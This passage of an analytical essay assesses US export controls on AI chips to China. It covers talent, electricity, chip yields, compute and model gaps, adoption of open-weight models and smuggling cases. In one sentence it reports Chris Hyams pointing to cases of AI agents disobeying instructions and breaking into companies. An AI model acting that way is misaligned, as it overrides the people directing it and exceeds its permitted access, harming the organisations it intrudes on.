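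By early December, hawks in Congress were close to a larger victory. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed stronger chip restrictions for the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, had not yet become law. It would ban sales to China of Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

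Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind that act, claimed that over 60% of Americans oppose sending the best chips to "our biggest adversary". IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that the survey he cited found 57% in favour of strict limits on such sales and 36% against. In the same survey, 64% said chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage first. The hawks therefore have broad support, though slightly less than Banks suggested.

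Rhodium Group expects muddled policy from Washington, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep it from committing fully to strict controls. This is a more moderate version of Han Feizi's argument, one in which China may be strong enough to make containment patchy but not to end it.

### Opposing containment without expecting China to win

Alvin Wang Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, rejects the race. He argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals soon copy any advance. America's nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted only four years. Graylin thinks that even a country that built superintelligence first would lose its advantage within weeks or months unless it was willing to launch an all-out attack on its rival.

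Graylin wants Washington to compete over diffusion, limit export controls to military and catastrophic threats, and talk to Beijing about safety. These proposals don't depend on China's economy being 2.5 times the size of America's, or on China overtaking anyone. Graylin expects many winners, and grants that some controls could gain useful time in the unlikely event of a war.

Graylin explains the case for cooperation with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. In Graylin's account, America is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI to work across its economy. But hawks believe one country can build superintelligence alone. The game assumes they are wrong, so Graylin cannot use it to persuade them.

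Graylin also recommends tit-for-tat, in which each side starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. This can work well when the game goes on for many rounds, because a side that cheats risks losing the other's future cooperation. A country that expected superintelligence to end the contest would have much less reason to worry about that loss.

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed and a board member of a political group that supports AI guardrails, objects to the race because of its dangers. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) wants the US and Chinese governments to make safety a shared priority. He points to recent cases of AI agents disobeying instructions and breaking into companies, a danger that would remain whichever country was ahead.

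## What the record shows by December 2026

Independent evidence supports Han Feizi's premises about talent, electricity and factories, but it does not support extending them to advanced chips. AI models are a mixed case, since Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute.

### Talent

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five research papers. OpenAlex, a research catalogue that records where authors have worked and studied, had affiliations for 201 of them. All but four of those had been affiliated with a Chinese institution, and 111 (55%) had never had an affiliation outside China. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

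In June 2026 the two researchers extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors for the Hoover Institution. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had never left China, almost the same share as before. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

These figures are rough. DeepSeek's author lists include people who label data or work in business and compliance. Some of the OpenAlex profiles probably belong to other people with the same name, since the "current" employers in the first study include Boston Children's Hospital and a drug company. Such mix-ups would mostly add foreign affiliations, so the true share who never left China could be higher. The larger problem is that the figures cover only DeepSeek.

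A broader study by Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of the think tank Carnegie China found a similar trend. In 2022, 46% of the world's leading AI researchers worked in the United States and 27% in China. By 2025, China's share had risen to 41% and the US share had fallen to 34%, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

Yet most of the top Chinese AI researchers who had already moved to America stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 who worked there in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. American laboratories depend heavily on such researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

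The two sets of findings are compatible if China gained mainly by keeping its new graduates. It has had less success attracting people from abroad. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one researcher had moved from the United States to China, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

In Freedom Frequency's November 2026 essay *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says American laboratories attract researchers with higher pay and much more compute. If Wang is right, the chip controls also help America compete for talent by giving ambitious researchers in Beijing a reason to leave.

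The columnist's ratio of 6.7 Chinese engineering graduates to every American one is of little use for judging the AI race. It counts the people who finished a course that their country calls engineering in a given year, which gives a rough idea of how easily a car maker or a power company can hire. It does not measure the quality of the courses or how many graduates go on to work as engineers, and American totals include foreign students, many of them Chinese. Frontier AI research also needs few people. Only 31 researchers worked on all seven DeepSeek papers.

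### Power, factories and chips

China's industrial strength helps its AI companies most by supplying electricity. Wang writes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, and is building 39 nuclear power plants while America is building none. The difference in electricity actually generated is less than tenfold, because much of the Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which often run below full power. But Wang thinks China, unlike America, can ensure that all its data centres have enough power.

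China's factories also give its developers somewhere to use AI. Beijing has made manufacturing an explicit focus of its AI policy, and some Chinese researchers believe that combining models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving models alone. Wang doesn't know whether they are right.

*From Chips to LLMs*, a mid-2026 overview by Kumar and Sahu, puts the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometre process, the share of finished chips that work, at about 20%. At that rate, SMIC has to discard about four chips for every one it can sell. SMIC lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print very fine circuits.

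Kumar and Sahu estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell processors have about three times the processing power of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950. David Feith, in a paper from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, puts Nvidia's lead at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027. The estimates may differ because they compare different Nvidia products or different kinds of calculation. Feith, who supports the controls, also says Huawei's newest chip still trails the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

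Using more chips can't fully make up the difference. According to Kumar and Sahu, processors running a large model can spend up to half their time exchanging data, and the controls have left Chinese data centres with slower connections.

China has still become much less dependent on foreign suppliers. By Kumar and Sahu's figures, its self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. That share also rises when imports fall, so production may not have quadrupled. If a country makes 10 of the 100 chips it uses and then loses half its imports, its self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 18% with no increase in production. The figure also counts chips that are much weaker than Nvidia's. Wang expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

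### Compute and models

Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and that America has roughly seven times as much compute, but gives no source for either number. The compute ratio is close to the 6 to 1 that Rhodium Group projects for 2027 if enforcement does not become stricter. The lead in months is harder to check because it depends on which models and tests one compares.

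On some tests, the best Chinese models score almost as well as the best American ones. Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford estimate that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, down from more than 30 percentage points in May 2023. DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at competitive coding, though it trailed the leading closed models in general knowledge. But small differences in scores can be misleading when a test has become easy. For example, a model that scores 95% makes two-thirds more mistakes than one that scores 97%.

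Chinese developers have done this well with a fraction of the compute partly through better design. V4 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each query and so needs less computation. Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is an inexpensive way to stay close to the leader, but it requires a stronger model to copy. A small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that China is about to overtake America.

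Six to nine months may not sound like much, but it matters how much models improve in that time. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months. A lag therefore converts into a gap in ability as follows:

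gap = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

The best public models in METR's report manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the best Chinese models lag by six months, the gap is about 3.2 times, so they would manage tasks of up to about 8.5 hours. If they lag by nine months, the gap is about 5.7 times, and the limit would be about 5 hours.

This calculation assumes that Chinese models follow the same trend, only later. If they improve more slowly on long tasks, the gap will keep growing, and short tests may not reveal it. METR's tasks are also mostly software, and a model with five times the time horizon is not necessarily five times as useful. Still, the pace of progress matters a lot to the argument over delay, because the same lag would amount to a gap of only 1.8 to 2.4 times if time horizons doubled every seven months instead.

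### Adoption

China does better at getting its AI models adopted, even inside the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, covered their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider the models a security risk that would take years to remove, and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

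Three companies are too few to establish market share, and the chairmen have a political reason to stress the threat. But they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the products' quality, so their judgement that the models work well is some evidence that they do.

Open weights also get around part of the chip shortage. An American company that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own or rented processors, so the Chinese developer needs no chips to serve that customer. But free downloads earn little. Wang points out that American laboratories can earn far more revenue, which helps them hire the best engineers.

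Inside China, developers or their customers have to obtain the chips. Kumar and Sahu judge that China cannot yet produce enough chips to run frontier models across the whole economy. Demand is unlikely to be the problem, since 84% of Chinese respondents to a Stanford survey were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

### Why the effect of the controls is hard to measure

The effect of the controls is the difference between the compute China would have had without them and the compute it has now. Nobody can observe what China would have had, and smuggling makes even its current compute uncertain.

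The best-known smuggling investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department has taken over the criminal case. Megaspeed says it takes its export-control obligations seriously and has cooperated with the American authorities.

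Singapore has been investigating false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), companies had shipped the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police were trying to find out whether they then went elsewhere. Police needed records from other countries and from Supermicro, the American supplier, which gave only limited cooperation. They found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations, but are still investigating the company and six other people.

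In late November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place.

The uncertainty matters because $4.8 billion would buy 120,000 processors at an assumed $40,000 each, nearly five times as many as CSIS thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If all of them reached China, the controls failed to stop a large transfer of computing power. If they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, they would have helped Chinese AI without appearing in any count of processors in China. If neither happened, Megaspeed did not add to China's compute.

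Prosecutors also allege more direct smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two associates with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China, Kumar and Sahu report. Taiwan charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 servers with advanced chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). These cases don't show how much smuggling occurs in total, because prosecutors can charge only the people they catch. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

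Stockpiles also delay the effects of export controls. DeepSeek trained its January 2025 model, R1, mainly on H800s it had acquired before Washington restricted them, so R1 is poor evidence about the stricter rules that followed. Reports suggest that DeepSeek trained even V4 partly on H800s, along with Huawei chips.

Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 could add to China's supply of AI chips, but in January 2026 Beijing told customs agents to block it. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect H200s to help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. According to Kumar and Sahu, ten approved companies could each buy up to 75,000, or 750,000 in all. By comparison, the American company xAI has about 555,000 of the newer Blackwell chips at a single site.

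Some of the sevenfold gap in compute exists because Beijing turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell, so neither critics nor hawks can attribute the whole gap to the export controls.

### Did the controls slow China or make it more self-reliant?

The best evidence that the controls slowed China comes from the chip factories. China's total compute without the controls is hard to estimate, but SMIC's low yield is much easier to explain because engineers know which machine the company lacks. Feith also credits American and allied controls with much of Nvidia's growing lead over Huawei. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded more cautiously that six years of restrictions had given America a commanding lead in important areas, but that the effect might not last.

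The evidence from models is weaker. Kumar and Sahu find that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the gap in chips widened, and conclude that America's hardware advantage is not producing much better models. This is a problem for hawks, who expect compute to decide the contest. But it does not show that the controls had no effect, since Chinese developers might have done even better with more chips.

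Some evidence also supports the claim that the controls sped up China's self-reliance. DeepSeek worked with Huawei before releasing V4 so that the model would run well on Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to it on the day it was released. DeepSeek would have had less reason to do this if it could have bought any Nvidia processor it wanted. But Beijing already wanted to replace foreign chips before the first controls on Huawei in 2019. The controls therefore probably sped up a change that China was already trying to make, though nobody can say by how much.

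The controls could slow China's progress and also make it more self-reliant, because they gave Huawei a captive market but limited how many good chips SMIC could make for it. Chinese AI companies are now much more likely to use Chinese chips than in 2020, but by Wang's account the compute gap between the US and China is still widening.
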